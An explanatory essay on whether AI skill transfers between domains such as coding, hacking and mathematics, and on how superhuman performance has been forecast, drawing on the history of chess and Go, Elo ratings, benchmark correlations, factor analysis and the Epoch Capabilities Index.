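# Whether AI skill in one domain carries over to others, and how to forecast superhuman performance in a specific skill

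## What transfer between skills means, and what counts as superhuman

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces new text, including computer code. One model can prove theorems, repair software and search a network for security flaws, and a new model is often better than its predecessor at all of these. Part of the reason may be transfer, which occurs when training in one domain makes a model better in another. A domain is a field of tasks that draw on similar knowledge and methods, such as mathematics or cybersecurity. How much transfer occurs matters for predicting when AI will surpass the best human specialists at a particular skill.

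### How a language model acquires its skills

Developers train a model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, and the training software adjusts the strengths of the network's connections when a prediction is wrong. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model with some knowledge of nearly everything people write about online.

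Post-training then refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as correct solutions to programming problems. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and the training software rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward comes from human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final number is right. This method suits mathematics and programming much better than essay writing, because answers in those fields are easy to check automatically.

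Transfer is easier to study in post-training than in pretraining. Pretraining mixes all domains in one enormous run, so it is hard to tell which pages produced which skill. Post-training usually focuses on a chosen subject, so a researcher can train a model on one subject and test it on another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier progress came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, while gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

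### Transfer has a direction

Researchers measure skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Transfer from domain A to domain B is then a difference between two scores:

transfer (A → B) = score on B after training on A − score on B before that training

A negative result means interference, where training on A has made performance on B worse. Transfer from B to A is a different quantity and needs its own experiment. For example, programming practice could raise security scores without security practice raising programming scores, or the reverse.

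The evidence that coding skill helps with hacking is mixed. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, compared related versions of the same models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string. Post-training for coding sometimes clearly raised the success rate and sometimes cut it substantially. The effect depended on whether the training examples taught the security reasoning that the challenges require.

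*SecureVibe* (2026) reports that models trained to write code without security flaws also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a general benchmark of repairs to real software. This is only weak evidence that practice at breaking into systems would make a model a better programmer, because writing secure code is already a form of programming.

The asymmetry is clearer in other pairs of domains. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model grading the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as direct training on mathematics with an automatic checker. But when models trained with a checker, their gains on open-ended tasks levelled off regardless of the prompts used. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports effects between reasoning domains that also depend on the order in which the model trains on them.

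Similarity of subject matter also doesn't predict transfer very well. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) trained six small open models on ten categories of code, one category at a time. All 60 combinations of model and category improved the average score on question answering, but only 24 improved the combined average for code and mathematics, where one would have expected the largest gains.

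Skills may transfer between domains because models learn working habits as well as subject knowledge. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a model scored higher on a hard software benchmark after training on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The trained model was better at forming a goal, sticking to it and checking its work. The paper treats the causal explanation as unproven until it is tested in controlled comparisons across tasks, models and training methods.

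### Four reasons why two scores can rise together

Suppose a new model beats its predecessor at both programming and hacking. This could have at least four explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

**Transfer** means that training in one skill causes a gain in another, as when programming practice makes a model better at hacking. To test for it, a researcher takes two copies of one base model, trains one on programming alone, trains the other for just as long on unrelated material, and tests both on hacking. The second copy is a control, needed because almost any extra training can make a model better at following instructions or laying out an answer. In an ablation, the researcher instead removes only the programming material from the full training recipe and measures how far the hacking score falls.

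Two skills can improve together because the model is larger or was pretrained on more data, even if neither skill helps the other. If this is the explanation, domains with no obvious connection to programming should improve too, and much of the gain should already be visible in the base model, before any post-training. The cleanest evidence comes from models of different sizes trained on the same mixture of data.

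**Separate training for each skill.** A model may improve at both programming and hacking because its developer bought training exercises for each. Removing the hacking exercises would then lower the hacking score and leave the programming score roughly where it was. Outsiders can look for uneven progress, with large jumps in the domains the developer cares about and little movement in neighbouring ones. A record of the training data would be the most direct evidence, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how most advanced models are developed.

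A model's benchmark score can rise with no gain in skill if the questions or their answers were in its training data. Researchers call this data contamination. A model that has benefited from it should score lower on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. To avoid contamination, some researchers never publish their tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of skill at designing machine-learning experiments, withholds all eight of its tasks.

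The distinction between leaked material and separate training can be unclear. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A developer may have trained its model on this contest, and the result would then overstate how well the model can do on a new problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they did this.

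### What a forecast of superhuman skill may mean

Forecasts of "human-level" or "superhuman" AI depend on a human baseline, the measured performance of some group of people on the same tasks. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a top level, superhuman, for systems that outperform every human. The percentiles count only people who have the skill, so outperforming 99% of the general public at radiology would not by itself qualify a system for any level. By this standard, Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion in 1997, is one level below superhuman, and the later chess program Stockfish is superhuman.

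The gap between levels of human skill can be large. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on the same scale as AI models, using published human scores on technical and scientific benchmarks. Average people scored 0.55, domain experts 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. On this scale, top performers are as far above domain experts as domain experts are above average people. The lab judged that models passed the domain-expert level in 2025 and forecast that they would reach the top-performer level in October 2027. It had only two to four data points for most groups, so the exact spacing is unreliable, but a forecaster who confused the two levels would be wrong by about two years.

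Even "expert level" depends on who took the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of specialists with or working towards doctorates scored 81%, while another group of PhD-level experts, recruited by OpenAI, scored 70%. A model that scored 75% would be above the second group but below the first. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes many contradictory headlines to such differences in the tasks and the people sampled. A fair comparison also requires giving people and models the same instructions and tools, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends. Its proposed baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is sensible for measuring general intelligence but much too low a bar for hacking.

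"Superhuman" can mean outperforming the typical expert, the best individual, or a team of experts, or it can mean doing work of equal quality at lower cost or higher speed. In an invented example, a large program has 100 hidden security flaws. A typical specialist finds 40 of them in a week, for $4,000 in wages. The best specialist finds 70, and a team of five finds 85. A model finds 60 in three hours, for $200. It outperforms the typical specialist and is far cheaper and faster, but it falls short of the best specialist and the team. If the model finds 72 with a budget of $50,000, it outperforms the best specialist, but few customers would pay that much.

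In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their best agent scored 95.2 points, beating nine of the professionals but not the top one, who scored 111.4. Some versions of the agent cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The top professional had scouted the network before the official start, and the ten recruits may not have included the world's best. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared agents with human teams on new problems from a live contest. The strongest agent would have placed second among the top ten teams, at a cost of $96.32.

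A cost comparison between a model and a professional should include the cost of reviewing the model's work and of its failed attempts. *GDPval* (2025), which compares models with professionals on tasks from the professionals' own jobs, adds the price of an expert's review to the price of each attempt and divides by the model's win rate, the share of attempts that graders prefer to the human's work. If a professional charges $400, the model costs $2, the review costs $60 and the model wins 40% of the time, then a satisfactory result costs $62 / 0.4 = $155 on average. The model is about 2.6 times cheaper than the professional, although it would appear 200 times cheaper if review and failures were ignored.

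Whether an AI agent outperforms people can also depend on the budget. In a guide to such measures, METR (2026) plots performance against spending for agents and for people. On most tasks today, the agent's curve starts higher and flattens sooner. METR estimated that the curves for the NanoGPT contest crossed between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model, and the agent outperformed people only at budgets below that point. The human curve is based on rough estimates, including interviews with two contributors.

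The choice of measure affects how fast AI's advantage appears to grow, as well as whether AI counts as superhuman. Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the experts' computing time to reach a matching score (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one thirtieth of the cost per run. Since December 2025, the leading models' advantage has doubled every 3.0 months when measured by computing time, but every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result. Forecasts extrapolated from the same experiments could therefore differ by years, depending on the measure used.

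### Why a forecast depends on transfer

After choosing a threshold, a forecaster has to decide which data to extrapolate. Someone who thinks that skills rise together, whether through transfer or through larger models, can extrapolate general trends. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Such an index is convenient for forecasting a narrow skill like hacking, where good tests are few and quickly become too easy. But if hacking improves mainly because developers train for it, the general trend could underestimate progress when a company decides to invest in hacking, and overestimate it when the company stops or removes hacking material from its training data. A forecaster who doubts transfer has to study evidence about the skill itself, including test results, what developers have trained on, and how good the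 best people are.

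## Chess and Go: superhuman skill that stayed in one game

Chess has the longest record of forecasts about when a machine would overtake the best people at a single skill. The forecasts began in the 1950s, and many named a year. Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones, has a shorter record that ended more abruptly.

### Forty years of chess forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon (1998) recalled that they made the forecast at an operations research conference and published it the next year. They had very little to extrapolate from. The strongest chess result they reported in the passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create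 arrived* (2020) was that several computers knew "the rudiments of chess". A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the forecast.

John McCarthy, another pioneer of the field, made a more modest prediction in 1968. After losing a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, he said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet that it would not. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating the mainframe program Chess 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He had written in 1973 that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he was narrowly right. The chess machine Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989, as the blog Chess for All Ages (2015) records.

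Other people underestimated machines. In 1984 specialists on a panel were divided over whether the best human player would ever lose to a machine, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Asked in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, replied "No way," according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built Deep Thought. Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

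By then some forecasters had begun to use data. In 1986 Levy extended the trend in chess programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and estimated that a program might reach world-champion level in 1994. Whitley (1993) reports this forecast from a book by Levy and Monty Newborn, along with a 1989 survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players. The average answer among those who gave a finite date was 2005. If the forecasts are judged against Deep Blue's win in 1997, Levy's was three years early and the survey average was eight years late.

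### How a rating trend gives a date

Levy could extend a trend because chess players share a scale of strength, the Elo rating. Players gain points when they score better than their rating predicts, and lose points when they score worse. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The expected score depends only on d, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, while Kasparov, the highest-rated human at the time, was rated 2851. The 51-point difference gave Rybka an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−51/400)) = 0.57 per game, or about 57 points from 100 games, compared with 50 for equally rated players.

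AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses these two ratings to date superhuman chess to 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's victory. It uses ratings because winning a match does not prove that a player has the higher rating. Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½, and a slightly weaker player can easily win a six-game match by that margin.

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster divides the remaining gap by the yearly gain:

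crossing year = current year + (best human rating − best program rating) / points gained per year

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has published a yearly list of program ratings since 1984, when the top program was rated 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. That was 1,220 points below Kasparov's 2851. The top rating rose by about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006, and at that rate a program would match Kasparov's rating in 2005 (1984 + 1,220/58). This estimate agrees with the actual date only because it uses a rate measured afterward. In 1984, a forecaster who expected 80 points a year would have predicted 1999, and one who expected 40 would have predicted 2014.

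Still, the trend was steady enough to be useful. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats it as a straight line and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. The steadiness plausibly comes from how chess programs search through possible moves and replies. Each additional move of depth multiplies the number of positions to examine, so exponential growth in computer speed increased search depth at a fairly constant rate.

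Whether Levy's forecast or the survey's looks better also depends on whether specialised hardware counts, and possibly neither forecast specified this. Deep Blue was a specialised machine, whereas the Swedish list rates programs on standard hardware. For a program on an ordinary computer, the survey's forecast of 2005 was almost exactly right and Levy's forecast of 1994 was more than ten years early.

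### Go fell sooner than its specialists expected

The methods that worked for chess did not work well for Go. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster in Go. It is also harder to judge who is ahead. Counting pieces gives a rough answer in chess, but Go has no equally simple count.

Go programs reached strong amateur ranks on an internet server around 2012 but still needed large handicaps against professionals. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that beating a top professional on equal terms might take another ten years, but it took two. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion. A researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) thought it "quite likely" that superhuman play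 was within reach. That March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Vazquez Nunez describes Lee as commonly regarded as the world's strongest player.

AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained to identify promising moves and predict the likely winner. It also used far more hardware than its predecessors. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo's match in October 2015 used 1,202 processors, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. A forecast extrapolated from the earlier programs would have been based on roughly the old methods and amounts of hardware.

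In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. As with Deep Blue, the win alone did not show that AlphaGo's rating was higher than his, but *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives an argument that comes close. In October 2017 a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points. The new version would have been stronger than Ke Jie if the May version could win just over 11% of its games against him, and it had won all three that they played.

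AI Impacts and Grace estimate that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in chess (1957 to 2006) and at least 30 in Go (before 1987 to 2017). The time from strong amateur play to defeating the world champion differed much more. It was 19 years in chess, if Chess 4.7 in 1978 counts as a strong amateur, and four or five in Go. A forecast for Go based on this stage in chess would have been more than a decade too late.

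### AlphaZero learned each game from scratch

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. AI Impacts puts its chess rating just below 3500, about 600 points above the best human rating ever recorded.

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these to look ahead, concentrating on promising lines, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays complete games against itself using this search. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

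DeepMind used this same procedure for all three games, but it trained a separate network for each one, starting from random connection strengths. The chess and Go networks were not interchangeable, because the chess network had 4,672 outputs for possible moves and the Go network had 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. So only the learning method carried over from game to game. This doesn't prove that chess practice can't help with Go, because DeepMind did not try to transfer anything learned in one game to another.

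A method's success in one domain is good evidence that it will work in similar domains if someone pays for the training, but much weaker evidence that skill will appear in a domain without training there.

### How well language models play chess

General-purpose language models are a better test of transfer, because one network handles every subject. If reasoning skill carried over freely, a model that can solve research-level mathematics problems should also be very strong at chess.

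Saplin had early models play against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, and they won no games. Models that reason at length before answering do better, but they can still be weak. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models and gave OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, a rating of only 758, which is about beginner level. None of the 13 models in *ChessArena* (2026) could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur.

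Ratings for newer models vary widely between leaderboards. *ChessBench* (2026), a Claude model's analysis of a public leaderboard, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top with a rating of 1149. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists the same model at 1869 on another leaderboard. On a single Elo scale, a player with a 720-point advantage would be expected to score 98% against its opponent, but Elo ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, according to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard. Both ratings are far below grandmaster level, which starts at about 2500.

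Part of the problem is keeping track of the board. In the *ChessBench* analysis, a Claude Opus model made legal moves only 8% of the time unaided, but 73% when given a list of them. Even a model with a 1% chance of an illegal move on each turn would make at least one in about a third of its 40-move games.

Models do better on single positions, and they are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with one best move. No model had reached 40% when the benchmark came out in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Epoch AI gave 20 puzzles each to five human players. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, scored 75%, and the others scored between 40% and 50%. AI models score about five percentage points lower on the puzzles given to humans than on the full set, so GPT-5.6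 Sol probably falls between the two groups.

The same model scored 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but few people could solve many of these problems, while a good club player could beat the model's score on the puzzles.

Training on chess itself makes a large difference. *ChessArena* reports that a small model with such training came close to much larger reasoning models. Researchers at Princeton built Queen, a language model of 4 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) that contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), Queen is rated 2697, and the engine's network by itself is rated 2987. Without that network, the language model's rating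 drops to 514 and it lost all 32 of its games, so Queen's grandmaster strength comes from a component that learned only chess.

Broad training seems to produce some chess skill, and more with each generation of models. It is hard to tell how much of that skill transferred from other domains, because models may have learned it directly from the many chess games and extensive commentary in their pretraining data. Developers could also have added chess exercises without disclosing it. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much training in mathematics and programming has contributed to chess skill, and in full games that limit has so far been low.

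### Why games are easier to forecast than other skills

The rules of chess and Go stay fixed, so a program from 1984 and one from 2020 play the same game. Hacking changes as defenders repair flaws and alter their systems, partly in response to attacks. A model could become better at finding weaknesses while the weaknesses become rarer. Programming changes too, as new tools and larger projects alter what counts as expert work.

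Chess and Go also have rating scales that can cover both people and programs. Thousands of rated games show how far a program is from the champion long before it catches up. Most other skills have only benchmarks, which few experts take. Statistical methods can place models and tasks on a common scale, but placing the best humans on it still requires testing them. Even in chess, ratings can't be reliably compared when models play in separate pools, as the conflicting ratings for Gemini show.

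Finally, a game program can practise as much as its developer can afford, and the rules determine who won. Mathematics is fairly similar, since software can check a formal proof, but someone still has to supply problems worth solving. In hacking, a program can often confirm that an attack worked, but realistic practice networks take effort to build. Practice is even scarcer in scientific research, where one experiment may take weeks and experts can disagree about whether the result was important.

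## Why AI benchmark scores rise together

Outside board games, forecasters mostly have to rely on benchmark scores. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, even when the subjects look unrelated. This correlation is the main statistical argument for expecting hacking, programming and mathematics to advance together, but transfer between skills is only one possible cause of it.

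### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and calculated a rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another coding benchmark would.

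Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these figures. For example, its data on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Four models from 2023 take two tests and score (20, 20), (20, 30), (30, 20) and (30, 30). The correlation between the two tests is zero among these four models. Four models from 2026 have the same scores plus 50 points on each test, so their correlation is also zero. But the Pearson correlation across all eight models is 0.96.

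Release dates and model size explain only part of why scores rise together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a steady trend over time accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of five benchmarks. With that trend removed, the benchmarks still had an average correlation of 0.71. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and found that adjusting for size lowered the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation could come partly from transfer, but it could also come from better training data or from developers with more money and skill.

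### Reducing a table of scores to one number

Researchers often summarise such tables with principal component analysis. They start with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and then:

1. Rescale each column to have the same average and the same spread, so that no benchmark dominates merely because its scores vary more.
2. Give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores, which produces one number per model.
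3. Search for the weights that make these numbers differ as much as possible between models, while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. The result is the first principal component.
4. Repeat the search for a second component that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The first component's share of the total variance shows how well one number per model can replace the whole table. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

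share of first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The first principal component accounts for 20% of the variance in five unrelated benchmarks. If the benchmarks have a correlation of 0.71, it accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 = 77%, the same figure Krakauer obtained from his data after removing the time trend. A large first component is therefore another way of expressing a high average correlation and adds no evidence about its cause.

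Psychologists developed a related method, factor analysis, to study human intelligence. It treats each test score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities, called factors, and an error specific to that test. Human test scores also rise and fall together, but less strongly than those of language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation between cognitive tests of about 0.45 to 0.50 in people, compared with 0.73 in its sample of models. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores more reliable.

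### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, but real tables are full of gaps because few developers test new models on old benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed to handle these gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes how to "stitch" benchmarks together. If several models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is. Researchers can then compare two models even if one was tested only on the easy benchmark and the other only on the hard one. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs results on at least four of them.

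The index assumes that a score depends on three quantities:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula closely resembles the Elo formula for chess, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

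Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, and a new model scores 73% on it. A capability of 155 fits this result, because α(C − D) = 0.1 × (155 − 145) = 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. The model has not been tested on benchmark B, which has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2. There α(C − D) = 0.2 × (155 − 160) = −1, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^1) = 27%. If a successor has a capability of 165, which is 10 points higher, its expected score on B is 73%. With a slope that steep, the benchmark will soon reach saturation.

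Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that bring the predicted scores close to the observed ones. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version combines item response theory, a method from educational testing, with Bayesian statistics, which express the uncertainty in each estimate. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

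The formula gives each model a single capability, so the index assumes a general factor. The best support for this assumption is that the predicted scores match the observed ones well. The index's correlation with individual benchmarks ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some agreement is inevitable because the index includes each of those benchmarks.

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate each model's capability again, using only benchmarks from one domain. In the example above, if B is a mathematics benchmark and the model scores 50% on it instead of the expected 27%, that result corresponds to a capability of 160. The model is then better at mathematics than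 its score on A would suggest. (The real calculation requires at least two benchmarks in the domain.)

The general index includes almost no hacking benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 of them for the cybersecurity version and re-estimated all the difficulties and slopes. Some models, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have a cybersecurity value but no general one.

The mathematics and general indices climb at the same overall pace because the method scales every domain to match the general index, so their shared pace isn't evidence of transfer. The domain versions can show a sudden jump in one domain, or a family of models that goes from weak to strong in it, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering over several years.

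### One factor or three?

Researchers looking for hidden factors in benchmark scores have found different numbers of them. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Ilić and Gignac tried a model with four abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but it didn't fit the scores. The model that did fit had one general capability factor and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

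Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied base models, before any post-training. The first component of the benchmark scores was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, and the next components, for reasoning and programming, were much smaller. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed newer benchmarks and found that a single factor was enough.

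| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, explaining 82% of the variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor explaining 66%, plus a weaker factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor explaining 75% |
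| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

These results conflict less than they appear to. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found are correlated, at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a model that is strong in one tends to be strong in the others. One could describe the same data as three related abilities or as a general ability with three branches. Their statistical model also fit the data poorly, as they expected with only 29 AI models.

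The factors a study finds also depend on which tests it includes. The language-modelling factor was based mainly on four tests of raw text prediction or grammar. The other studies in the table didn't include such tests, and they might have found a similar factor if they had.

Studies also disagree because they use different rules for deciding how many factors are real. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of 421 model configurations, found that the number of additional factors depends on this rule as much as on the data. One common rule keeps any component that explains more variance than a single benchmark contributes. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it explains more variance than those found in random data of the same size. In one of Krakauer's analyses, covering nine models and six benchmarks, the second component explained as much variance as 1.49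 benchmarks contribute. This was enough for the common rule, which requires more than 1, but not for parallel analysis, which required 1.92.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers moved away from a shared approach of training larger models on more data. Such specialisation would make general trends less useful for forecasting any particular skill.

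The evidence for the decline is thin, however. With only seven models in each period, a correlation of 0.90 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.46 to 0.99, so a fall of this size could easily be due to chance. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the maximum, the real differences between models shrink and random error accounts for more of the variation in scores, which lowers correlations even without any specialisation. For the period after September 2024, which includes the first reasoning models, Krakauer had only four models, too few to test for a second factor.

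Krakauer also reports that after he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of trade-offs between skills, but the calculation would produce negative correlations even without trade-offs. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. A model that scores above expectations on one benchmark must then score below them on another, and the average correlation will be about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25.

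The exceptions were competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which remained positively correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. These pairs may share something beyond general capability.

### What the tests measure

A correlation between a "mathematics" benchmark and a "coding" benchmark is hard to interpret unless each one measures the skill it is named after. Psychologists call this property construct validity. According to Kearns, it requires that scores on different mathematics benchmarks correlate with each other, and that they correlate less with scores on benchmarks of other subjects, such as history. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there is no statistical basis for calling any of them a measure of mathematics in particular.

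Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. A standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the explained variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then put the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom, and included model size in the analysis. With these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

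This only partly supports Kearns's conclusion. When Kearns changed the scale but left model size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the change of scale apparently split the dominant factor, and the size of a "general factor" can depend on how researchers treat the scores. All three new factors also rose with model size.

The ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) team thinks factor analysis is the wrong tool for this job. Their study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). They argue that factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. If nearly all of them have the ability, or nearly none do, the ability explains no variance and doesn't appear as a factor. Factor analysis works well enough for people, whose abilities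 have a stable structure, but the population of AI models changes every few months. By the same logic, programming practice could be essential for hacking and still not show up in the correlations if every model in the sample had about the same amount of it.

ADeLe instead starts with 18 dimensions chosen in advance, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A language model rates how much of each a question requires. In *Scales++* (2025), which reuses most of these dimensions, GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on every dimension. Researchers then profile a model's strengths and weaknesses by measuring how often it succeeds at each level of demand.

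The ADeLe Team used these ratings to check 14 benchmarks, comparing the abilities each was supposed to measure with those it did measure. The best result was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine benchmarks scored zero. These figures depend on the team's own list of abilities, but they suggest that overlap between tests is another reason scores in different domains rise together. A mathematics question and a coding question may both require careful reading of a long problem, so a model that gets better at reading will improve on both.

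### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extreme explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so raising it improves the model across the board. In a "contingent" world, abilities are independent, and improving each one takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

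The article illustrates the contingent picture with AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Its example of the deep picture is early large language models, which outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks even though they were trained only to predict text from the web.

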